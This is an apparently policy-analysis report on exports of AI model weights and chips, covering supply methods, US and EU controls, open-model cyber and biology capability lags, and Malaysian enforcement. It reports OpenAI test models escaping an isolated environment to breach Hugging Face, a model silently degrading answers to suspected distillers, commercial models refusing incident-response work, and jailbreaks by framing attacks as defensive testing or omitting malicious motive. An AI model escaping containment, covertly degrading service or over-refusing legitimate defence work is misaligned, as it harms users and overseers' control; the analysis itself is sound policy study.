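The November rule limits the chips that Chinese companies can rent, but a buyer anywhere can still get a finished model. A developer in Paris, Toronto, Abu Dhabi or Seoul can supply a foreign customer in four ways. With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and the customer uses it over a network. The developer can also install the model on the customer's machines under a service contract, or license the weights to named buyers, who run and adapt them without further help. Finally, it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

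| Way of supplying the model | Can the developer identify users? | Can it see misuse? | Can it update safeguards? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | It knows the account holder, but not always who is behind the account | Yes, from users' questions | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Installation on the customer's machines | It knows the customer, but not the customer's staff or clients | Only through audits or logs the customer shares | Only if the customer installs the update | Only with a technical lock or the customer's help |
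| Weights license to named buyers | It knows the buyers | Only if somebody reports it | It can offer a new version, but the old one still runs | It can end the license but cannot delete the copy |
| Open release | No | No | Only for people who choose the new version | No |

### Which terms a seller can enforce

Of the four, only hosted access lets the seller routinely look for misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against roughly thirty organizations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the hackers got the model to help by presenting the attacks as defensive security testing, and that it did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A small number of intrusions succeeded before Anthropic detected the campaign.

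A host can therefore enforce a ban on particular uses, at least against customers it catches. Limits on who the customer is are harder to enforce, because people resell accounts and register them under false names. The American order of June 2026 set such a limit, and Anthropic could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

Customers such as banks and ministries like to install a model on their own servers because nobody outside, including the developer, can read their data. Mistral offered its Medium 3 model on these terms in 2025, and Cohere sells private installations of its Command models. The same privacy prevents the seller from seeing misuse. A developer can still insist on audits, or build in a key that expires unless the company renews it, much as NSO's customers needed regular updates for Pegasus. The key lets the developer enforce payment and the contract's end date,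 but the developer would have to learn of weapons research, for example, before it could enforce a ban on it.

Developers often sell licenses to named buyers while also offering the same model as a public download. In 2024 Mistral published the weights of its Large 2 model for research and non-commercial use and sold commercial licenses separately. Cohere released Command A on similar terms in March 2025, as did LG, the South Korean electronics group, with EXAONE 4.0 that July. The developer learns which companies request a commercial license, but a company that ignores the terms can download the same weights without requesting one.

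Open models come with different restrictions on use. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government laboratory, published Falcon 3 in December 2024 with an acceptable use policy. Mistral Large 3 came out a year later under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that does not restrict what users do with the model. This difference may matter in court but matters much less in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's license explicitly prohibited this. Meta could not get the copies back even if it could prove a breach.

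Mistral's newest model, Large 4, went from hosted access to open weights in just over three weeks. Mistral opened a hosted preview of the trillion-parameter model on 6 October 2026. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from a French site that tests AI companies' claims, found that the documentation listed the license for the promised release as "coming soon". During the preview, Mistral could still see how people used the model, and could change or withdraw it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training in this period raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defense. On 29 October Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Since then it has been able to fix or withdraw only the version it hosts.

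Mistral announced in February 2026 that it would stop serving Large 2.1 at the end of May, according to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to AI services. Users of the hosted version had three months to move to another model, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using Large 2.1.

### How weights change after release

A developer can recognize an exact copy of its weights by comparing the files. But people who download a model often change it, and then the files no longer match.

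The most common change to an exported model is fine-tuning, or further training on new data, for example to improve its Korean or its knowledge of tax law. Fine-tuning can also cheaply remove safeguards the developer trained into the model. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A license term requiring the buyer to keep the safeguards is therefore hard to enforce even against an honest buyer, who may breach it without knowing.

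Models also spread between countries through fine-tuning. In September 2025, G42 and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI released K2 Think under Apache 2.0, having built it by fine-tuning a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two months earlier, the South Korean phone company SK Telecom had also fine-tuned an Alibaba model. A government that wants to know where an Emirati or Korean model's abilities come from may have to trace it through several developers, some in countries it does not trust.

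Merging combines the weights of two models with the same structure. In the simplest version, the user averages them, so a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. Merging needs no training run, so limits on chips barely affect it. It also makes licenses harder to apply, since one of the original models may have a license that bans commercial use and the other a license that allows any use.

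A rival can use distillation to copy some of the abilities of even a hosted model, because it needs only the stronger model's answers, not its weights. Only the host can resist this, and its defenses can hurt ordinary customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that on 11 June 2026 Anthropic apologized because its Fable 5 model had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate it. A wrongly suspected customer would have received worse answers without knowing why.

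### The American control on model weights

The United States has tried once to set a general rule for exports of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including later fine-tuning. Exporters needed a license to send the weights of these models to any country. BIS would presume denial unless the destination was one of 18 close allies, but companies based in those countries or the United States did not need a license if they met BIS's security conditions.

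BIS said it was so strict mainly because a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything a model can do, and because officials would struggle to stop further copying once a copy was out. The bureau used training compute as a stand-in for capability, but acknowledged that better measures might appear.

Published weights were exempt, because in January 2025 BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It knew of no open model that had reached 10^26 operations. People could also fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training did not exceed

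the larger of 2 × 10^25 operations and 0.25 × *T*,

where *T* is the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model. If *T* were 4 × 10^26, for example, a company could add up to 10^26 operations of its own.

Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt too. This made sense, since there is little reason to steal a model weaker than one you can download. But it meant the scope of the American rule depended on what developers such as Mistral and Moonshot published. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

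The rule probably would not have covered Mistral Large 4 even if its weights had stayed secret. Le Recul reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If those were Blackwells, they would be equivalent to about 9,500 H100s and would need roughly a year at a third of their peak speed to perform 10^26 operations.

The control never affected an export. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but according to GAO, companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that shortly before that date, the head of BIS told his officers not to enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission also removed the entry for weights.

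The repealed rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access, because BIS wanted foreigners to be able to use American models without holding copies. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department restricted access to two hosted models. It used general powers that remain in place despite the rule's repeal, so it can send another company a similar order. Developers no longer have a published threshold for judging when to expect one.

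### What other governments require

The EU has the strictest binding rules for developers among the middle powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the former American threshold. On the same assumptions, Mistral would pass that mark in about five weeks using its 3,800 chips. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives details, and Mistral has reportedly signed it. Developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, so the code emphasizes safeguards before release and warnings to later users.

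These duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. A French developer that sold a model only in Africa or Asia would fall outside them, though most developers sell the same model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether European rules therefore protect buyers elsewhere. One side argues that they do, because the code's safety measures change the model itself and a separate version for each market would cost too much. The other argues that much of the law concerns documents, which a company can supply only in Europe. Both could be right about different duties. A safeguard trained into the model stays in exported copies, at least until somebody fine-tunes them, but a foreign buyer may never see the risk assessment.

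The Act does not require developers to screen their foreign customers. The closest thing to an end-use control is a catch-all clause in the EU's separate regulation on dual-use exports. It lets authorities require a license for an unlisted item, including software, if they inform the exporter that the item may be intended for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons program. This could stop a sale of unpublished weights to a suspicious laboratory, but the authorities would have to know about the sale first.

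Outside the EU, binding duties on developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction except the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems almost four times as often as their capabilities, so authorities generally have to wait for harm before they can act. The harm may occur in the importing country, whose regulators have no power over the developer. Most of the public bodies that evaluate models also lack the power to act on their results. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample for model providers.

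### Copies in foreign data centers

Hosted access does not always keep the weights in the developer's own country. A company that serves customers from data centers in Abu Dhabi or Johor needs a copy of its model there, so building more data centers abroad creates more places where someone could steal the weights. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, but warned that some risk of theft remained even with a trusted operator in an allied country.

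Stealing weights differs from diverting chips in a way that defeats most end-use checks. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts every server and matches every serial number will find nothing missing. The files are also small compared with the hardware. If each of a trillion parameters takes two bytes, the whole model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the transfer would take

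(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes.

A data center that answers questions in text sends out very little data, so its operator can defend against theft by capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At 100 megabits a second, copying them out would take almost two days, long enough for a monitoring team to notice. A cap works less well at a site that also produces video, and it doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive.

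Specialist firms get broken into as well. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models under test escaped from an environment the company believed was isolated, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had turned down the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. A data center operator in a new market would have to guard against the same mistakes and foreign intelligence services.

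The 2025 rule would have imposed security conditions on holding American model weights abroad. Since its repeal, the weights' protection has depended on what developers require of their hosts and on the license terms for the chips, which in the Gulf are largely secret. The Emirates' reported plan to split their campus into many smaller sites could make models harder to protect, because each site that serves a model needs a copy of it.

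### When Washington cut off access

Middle powers also import models, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly a supplier's government could stop them. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The American order stopping this came less than two weeks later (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The EU had negotiated for weeks and lost its access within days of being offered it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

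The order of 12 June reportedly came after someone found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the warnings to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. According to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 on 26 June. Foreign partners had to wait. The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

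Washington had a reasonable case for acting. If the reported flaw was real, the models could have helped criminals anywhere. Anthropic hosted the models, so it could withdraw them, repair the safeguards and restore access. But Washington published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Its order also cut off foreign security teams that were using the models to find and fix flaws.

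Many commentators think the episode will push other countries toward models that nobody can switch off. The French president said that European governments could not build on systems that might disappear overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, argues that the ban itself made open models more attractive. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

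This is evidence of what sellers and analysts expect, and Mistral's sales pitch shows only that the company thinks the fear is common. Nobody has yet measured how many customers switched because of the order, which lasted 18 days. Cheap open models were already winning customers before June.

Woodward and Rogoyski support the argument with historical examples. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China developed theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. American export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because the software spread anyway.

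The comparison with GPS is imperfect because a leading AI model doesn't stay useful for as many years as a satellite system. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would be about 8 to 43 times higher after three years. Few middle powers could keep up, so most that want independence will adopt an open-weight model and adapt it. They would still depend on others for the next version. China could restrict its companies' future releases, and countries that run the models themselves still need chips, most of which fall under American rules.

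How strongly denial pushes countries toward alternatives depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and the cheap or open ones. If the gap is small, customers can switch and lose little. If it is large, they lose a lot but have more reason to bargain for access. Winter-Levy therefore advises middle powers to hold something the American AI industry needs, such as a position in the chip supply chain. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in Lawfare, doubt that export controls can stop the spread of frontier AI and would put more effort into regulating it at home.

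The customers most worried about being cut off will want models whose sellers can't watch or stop them, which is a problem for end-use control. A government agency that moves from a hosted American model to a downloaded one no longer has a supplier that could spot an intruder misusing its account. Washington could reduce the incentive to move by publishing the grounds on which it would suspend a model and promising allies notice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that middle powers negotiate guarantees of access. But after June, customers may doubt that such a promise would be kept in the next emergency.

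## What dangerous capability these exports add

A customer who switches from a hosted American model to a downloaded European one becomes harder to monitor, but may not become more dangerous. Anyone with the hardware can already download strong models from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. A French or Emirati model therefore adds a dangerous capability only if it does something harmful better than those models, or equally well on cheaper machines. Exported computing power has to be assessed separately, because chips can't be downloaded.

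### How far free models trail in hacking

Evaluators have measured cyberattack capability better than any other dangerous capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, first tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from problems for a data analyst to ones that call for ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

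The second test, called The Last Ones, simulated a company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of a weaker closed model that was seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders.

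AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The narrowing is less certain than the lag because the two ranges overlap and AISI has not published the 2025 results for individual models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out the same month. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones. Three months later, Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

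The joint test also used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The best closed models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any program on the machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

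The testers switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. For a criminal, the practical difference between a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one is therefore smaller than the difference in these scores, and the weaker Chinese model may be more useful on some tasks because it doesn't refuse.

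Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cyber index and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. CyberGym tests only one of several cyber skills, which may explain the difference.

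| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Area | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |

These lags are measured between release dates, and the best closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network in every run they completed, although AISI had planted no route for them to find. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lag of six or seven months would put an equally capable downloadable model in the spring of 2027.

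### Where middle-power models stand

Nobody has published a comparable test of a middle-power model. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no evaluation of a model from Mistral, Cohere, the Emirates or South Korea. CAISI's published comparisons cover American and Chinese models. Özcan and colleagues noted that, as of July 2025, Mistral itself had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no tests of dangerous capabilities.

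Training compute is an indirect measure of capability. Mistral trained its Large 3 model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Mistral AI Unveils Powerful Open Source Models for Advanced AI Applications* (2025). If those chips ran for three months at a third of their peak speed, they performed about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of California's 10^26 frontier threshold. Large 4 had perhaps three times as much computing power. Compute alone would suggest that both models trail the American frontier by more than the best Chinese models do, but developers differ in how much they get out of each chip.

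Mistral promotes Large 4 as the best open model. If it were the best at hacking, its release in October 2026 would have added hacking capability that Chinese models had not already supplied. An outside test could show whether it is, and the case of GLM-5.2 suggests one is needed. Z.ai rated that model's coding between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on a well-known public coding benchmark and by 38 points on the private test.

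A middle-power model could also add dangerous capability by running on less hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and its compressed version takes up about 750 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* lists even the old A100 among the chips that can run it. A criminal with two or three used A100s could run Medium 3.5 but not GLM-5.2. However, small alternatives already exist. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a gaming computer has, and the Chinese company Alibaba publishes small versions of its Qwen models.

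### What the biology tests measure

Tests of whether models can help with biological weapons are harder to interpret. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological filters off, and the model outscored every human expert on written tests of specialist knowledge. Open models trail by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. If the same lag holds in biology, a downloadable model would have reached GPT-5.5's level around August 2026. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

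The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests but helped with every exploit-building task that didn't sound malicious, so a user could get more help by leaving out a malicious motive.

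CAISI scored whether the model answered the biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it would not help anyone make a weapon.

The few public results for Mistral have similar limits. AVID (2025), a database of AI flaws, records that a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model correctly answered 77.6 percent of the questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, where guessing would give 25 percent. A good score shows that the model can recall relevant facts, many of which are in textbooks, but is little evidence of whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

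A study reported by Euronews (2025) found two of Mistral's Pixtral models 18 to 40 times more likely than competitors to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. A ratio of 40 can reflect low absolute rates, such as 2 percent compared with 0.05 percent. The study measured how readily the models answered, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals. The public evidence is therefore not enough to establish whether any middle-power model gives a buyer more dangerous biological capability than GLM-5.2 does.

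Protein-design models are much smaller than chatbots but may matter as much for dangerous capability. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from such a model's training data worked as a safeguard, but that later fine-tuning might restore what was removed.

### A model of withholding

Commey (2026) models the counterfactual formally in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* In its setup, a laboratory has already built an AI model useful for both attack and defense, and a planner who cares about society as a whole chooses among four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, or publishing it with hardly any.

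Three kinds of users then matter. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence services, can steal the model, copy its abilities by distillation or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software. If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute, and the chance of having one after *t* years is

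1 − e^(−λ*t*),

where λ is how fast that group finds substitutes. Commey assumes that the groups' waits are independent, which rules out a leak that serves everyone at once. A group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing, and the laboratory sticks to its announced plan.

Withholding a capability gives adversaries more time with it than defenders (counting earlier time more heavily) exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey stresses that this does not make release the better policy, because release also gives the capability to opportunists and cannot be undone.

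Take the paper's illustrative rates, 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute. Release gives the model to the rest. With Commey's figures for how useful it is to each group, 1.10 and 0.95, release adds

adversaries: 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43
defenders: 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47.

If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in an adversary's, releasing the model prevents slightly more harm than it causes, before counting opportunists. Opportunists have almost no substitutes for the model, so they gain nearly its full capability, say 1 unit. If a unit in their hands does more than about 5 percent as much harm as a unit in an adversary's, release causes more harm than it prevents, even before counting any harm from being unable to recall the model.

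The result is sensitive to the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, hosting in 18 percent and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7 percent. Hosting was best in 8 percent of combinations when the inputs stayed in a narrow range and in 32 percent when the range was wide. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, and they are not probabilities. Nobody has measured the actual rates.

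The model still helps a middle-power developer decide whether to publish. Suppose a Korean company has an AI model that is no better than GLM-5.3 at anything harmful and needs the same hardware. Everyone, including opportunists, already has an adequate substitute, so publishing it adds almost no dangerous capability. If the Korean model is clearly better at harmful tasks, or runs on much cheaper machines, the full calculation applies.

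Commey's formula for the head start can also be applied to GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks over the cyber risk while selected security partners used the model. At Commey's illustrative rates, the chance that a typical partner puts a defense in place before both the release and an adversary's substitute is

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 0.95) × (1 − e^(−(2.5 + 0.95) × 2/52)) ≈ 9 percent,

where 2.5 is the rate at which partners deploy defenses, or once every five months on average. Unless the partners were much faster than that, two weeks bought little protection.

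### Does restriction make things worse?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to AI can make it less safe. People who cannot get models legitimately turn to unofficial tools, smuggled chips and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, where nobody monitors their use. Countries without computing power of their own would also depend more on foreign clouds. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Restriction also doesn't prevent the cheapest attack. In one experiment, training a model hosted by OpenAI on as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid its safety training.

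The best case for open weights comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's response team first asked commercial models to help analyze the attack. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, which triggered safeguards meant to stop attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

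There are good answers to parts of this argument. Gomes's evidence of displacement comes mainly from chip smuggling and from a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. That shows people get around bans when a tool is convenient, but not how many dangerous users would find a substitute as good as the withheld model. A host that learns of the 20-cent attack can screen customers' training data or stop offering fine-tuning, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. Hugging Face needed a copy it could run itself, but a developer could have given one to vetted responders without publishing the model. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models.

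Gomes is right that a small hospital in Kenya may wait indefinitely to be vetted. But the hospital can already download GLM-5.2, so a weaker model from Paris or Seoul would not help it much. The disagreement over vetting matters most for models more capable than the best existing open ones, and those have lately come from China, which middle powers' export rules don't cover.

### What 1,000 or 35,000 chips can do

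Exported computing power has no free substitute. The table below assumes that the current chip is Nvidia's Blackwell, that each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, and that training reaches a third of peak speed. The larger cluster is the size the US government licensed for each of the two Gulf buyers in November 2025.

| | 1,000 chips | 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 2,500 | 87,500 |
| Cost at about $31,000 a chip | $31 million | $1.1 billion |
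| Time to train with 10^25 operations | About 140 days | About 4 days |
| Time to train with 10^26 operations | Nearly 4 years | About 40 days |
| Copies of GLM-5.2, at eight chips each | 125 | 4,375 |
| Copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each | 15 | 546 |

With 1,000 chips, a developer could train something like Mistral Large 3, slightly more slowly than Mistral did. With 35,000, it could repeat that run in a few days, try dozens of variations and still train a model using more than 10^26 operations within two months. It would still need data, engineers and a good training method.

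A cluster can run more tasks than it has copies of a model, because each copy serves many tasks at once. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, $46 would rent an eight-chip server for about two hours. By that rough estimate, 1,000 chips could support about 1,500 attempts a day, and 35,000 chips about 55,000.

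Repeated attempts partly make up for a weak model. If Kimi K3 succeeds once in ten tries and each try is independent, 22 tries give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. One success in ten tries is little evidence for that estimate, and in a real company the earlier failures might set off alarms. An attacker who keeps trying with an average model is still a serious problem for organizations with poor defenses. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

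### Whose bottleneck the chips remove

A small criminal or terrorist group gains little from an exported cluster. It could not afford one and, at $46 an attempt, does not need one. Its hacking is limited by how capable the freely available models are and by its own ability to choose targets and profit from a break-in. A biological weapon would also require materials and people who can do the laboratory work. End-use controls on large clusters therefore do little about small groups, which rely on whatever model weights are freely available.

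A thousand chips would let a startup in Nairobi adapt open models and serve a whole country, but they would add little to a leading Chinese developer's compute. Even 35,000 Blackwells come to about 9 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use abroad, though a single cluster of that size is more useful for training than the same chips spread over many sites.

States with money but few chips gain most from these exports. China and the United States already control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, by the figure Woodward and Rogoyski use. With 1,000 chips, such a state could use open models to analyze captured documents or attack foreign networks without any hosting company seeing the work. With 35,000, it could train its own model on military data with whatever safeguards it chose, and no foreign company could withdraw the model. The chips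 remove its main bottleneck, while the finished models that middle powers offer add much less.

### Chips and models in military hands

The evidence of military use is stronger on who bought the chips than on how they used them. C4ADS found that most of the Chinese universities and institutes that bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for about $1.7 million, had ties to the government and the defense industry. WireScreen identified 374 suppliers from military and government procurement records, which tie the chips more directly to the state. AsiaOne also reported in October 2026 that a military-linked university had bought H200s.

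A procurement record names an item and a buyer but seldom proves what the buyer used the item for. A university with defense contracts, for example, also has medical researchers. The number of chips also limits what a buyer can do with them. Fifty-six chips, a count that C4ADS considers too low, fill seven servers. Those servers could run several copies of GLM-5.2 or fine-tune a smaller model to read satellite images, but they would need well over a decade to train a model that requires 10^25 operations.

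The allegation about Chinese military use of Meta's open weights concerns an American developer, and it matters less than it did. A Chinese defense laboratory could now use the domestic models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 without breaking a foreign license. The Emirati armed forces can now buy advanced American chips lawfully, so their use of those chips would not be diversion.

The clearest evidence that a state's agents used an exported model comes from a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the group used a hosted service. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, people stepped in at only a few decision points, although the model sometimes invented results that the hackers had to check. The campaign involved spying, not combat, and the attribution is Anthropic's own.

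## Host-country enforcement and the tracking of chips

Finished models spread freely, but a chip stays in one place until somebody moves it, so an outsider can in principle find it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, while the countries that receive the chips have customs officers at every port and police who can search a company's accounts. Whether these countries look for the chips depends on what their own law forbids and how much business they could lose.

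### What a hub stands to lose

Malaysia has more at stake than most host countries. It approved RM1.25 billion of data center investment in 2021, 0.4 percent of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, and the share rose to 43.9 percent (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By the end of September, the total for data centers and cloud computing had reached RM123.5 billion, about $30 billion (Mustaffa 2026, *Sudden chill amid a boom*).

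People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia limits its cloud partners to 49 percent Chinese business, so the sector as a whole may already be close to that ceiling. A government that questioned every Chinese tenant would put much of this business at risk. Malaysian law does not require data centers to disclose their end users.

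Ignoring violations has also become expensive. YTL Power, whose group runs data centers in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value in the week in November 2026 when the scandal over the cloud company Megaspeed broke. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for new data centers and expected delays of up to six months. One said that no lender would lend to a company once Washington began to investigate it. Honest operators also bear these costs, which gives them a reason to want better enforcement.

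On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was not investigating Megaspeed's local unit because it had seen no credible evidence and received no formal foreign request. Two days later he said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, as reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 13 November his ministry added that its visits to data centers did not mean that anyone had been cleared, and that it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country lawfully.

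By 18 November Johari was telling operators to comply with the new American rules (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally explained the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026). No Malaysian law had changed in those eight days. The threat to the chip supply seems to have been the main reason for his instruction.

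### Malaysia's permit rule

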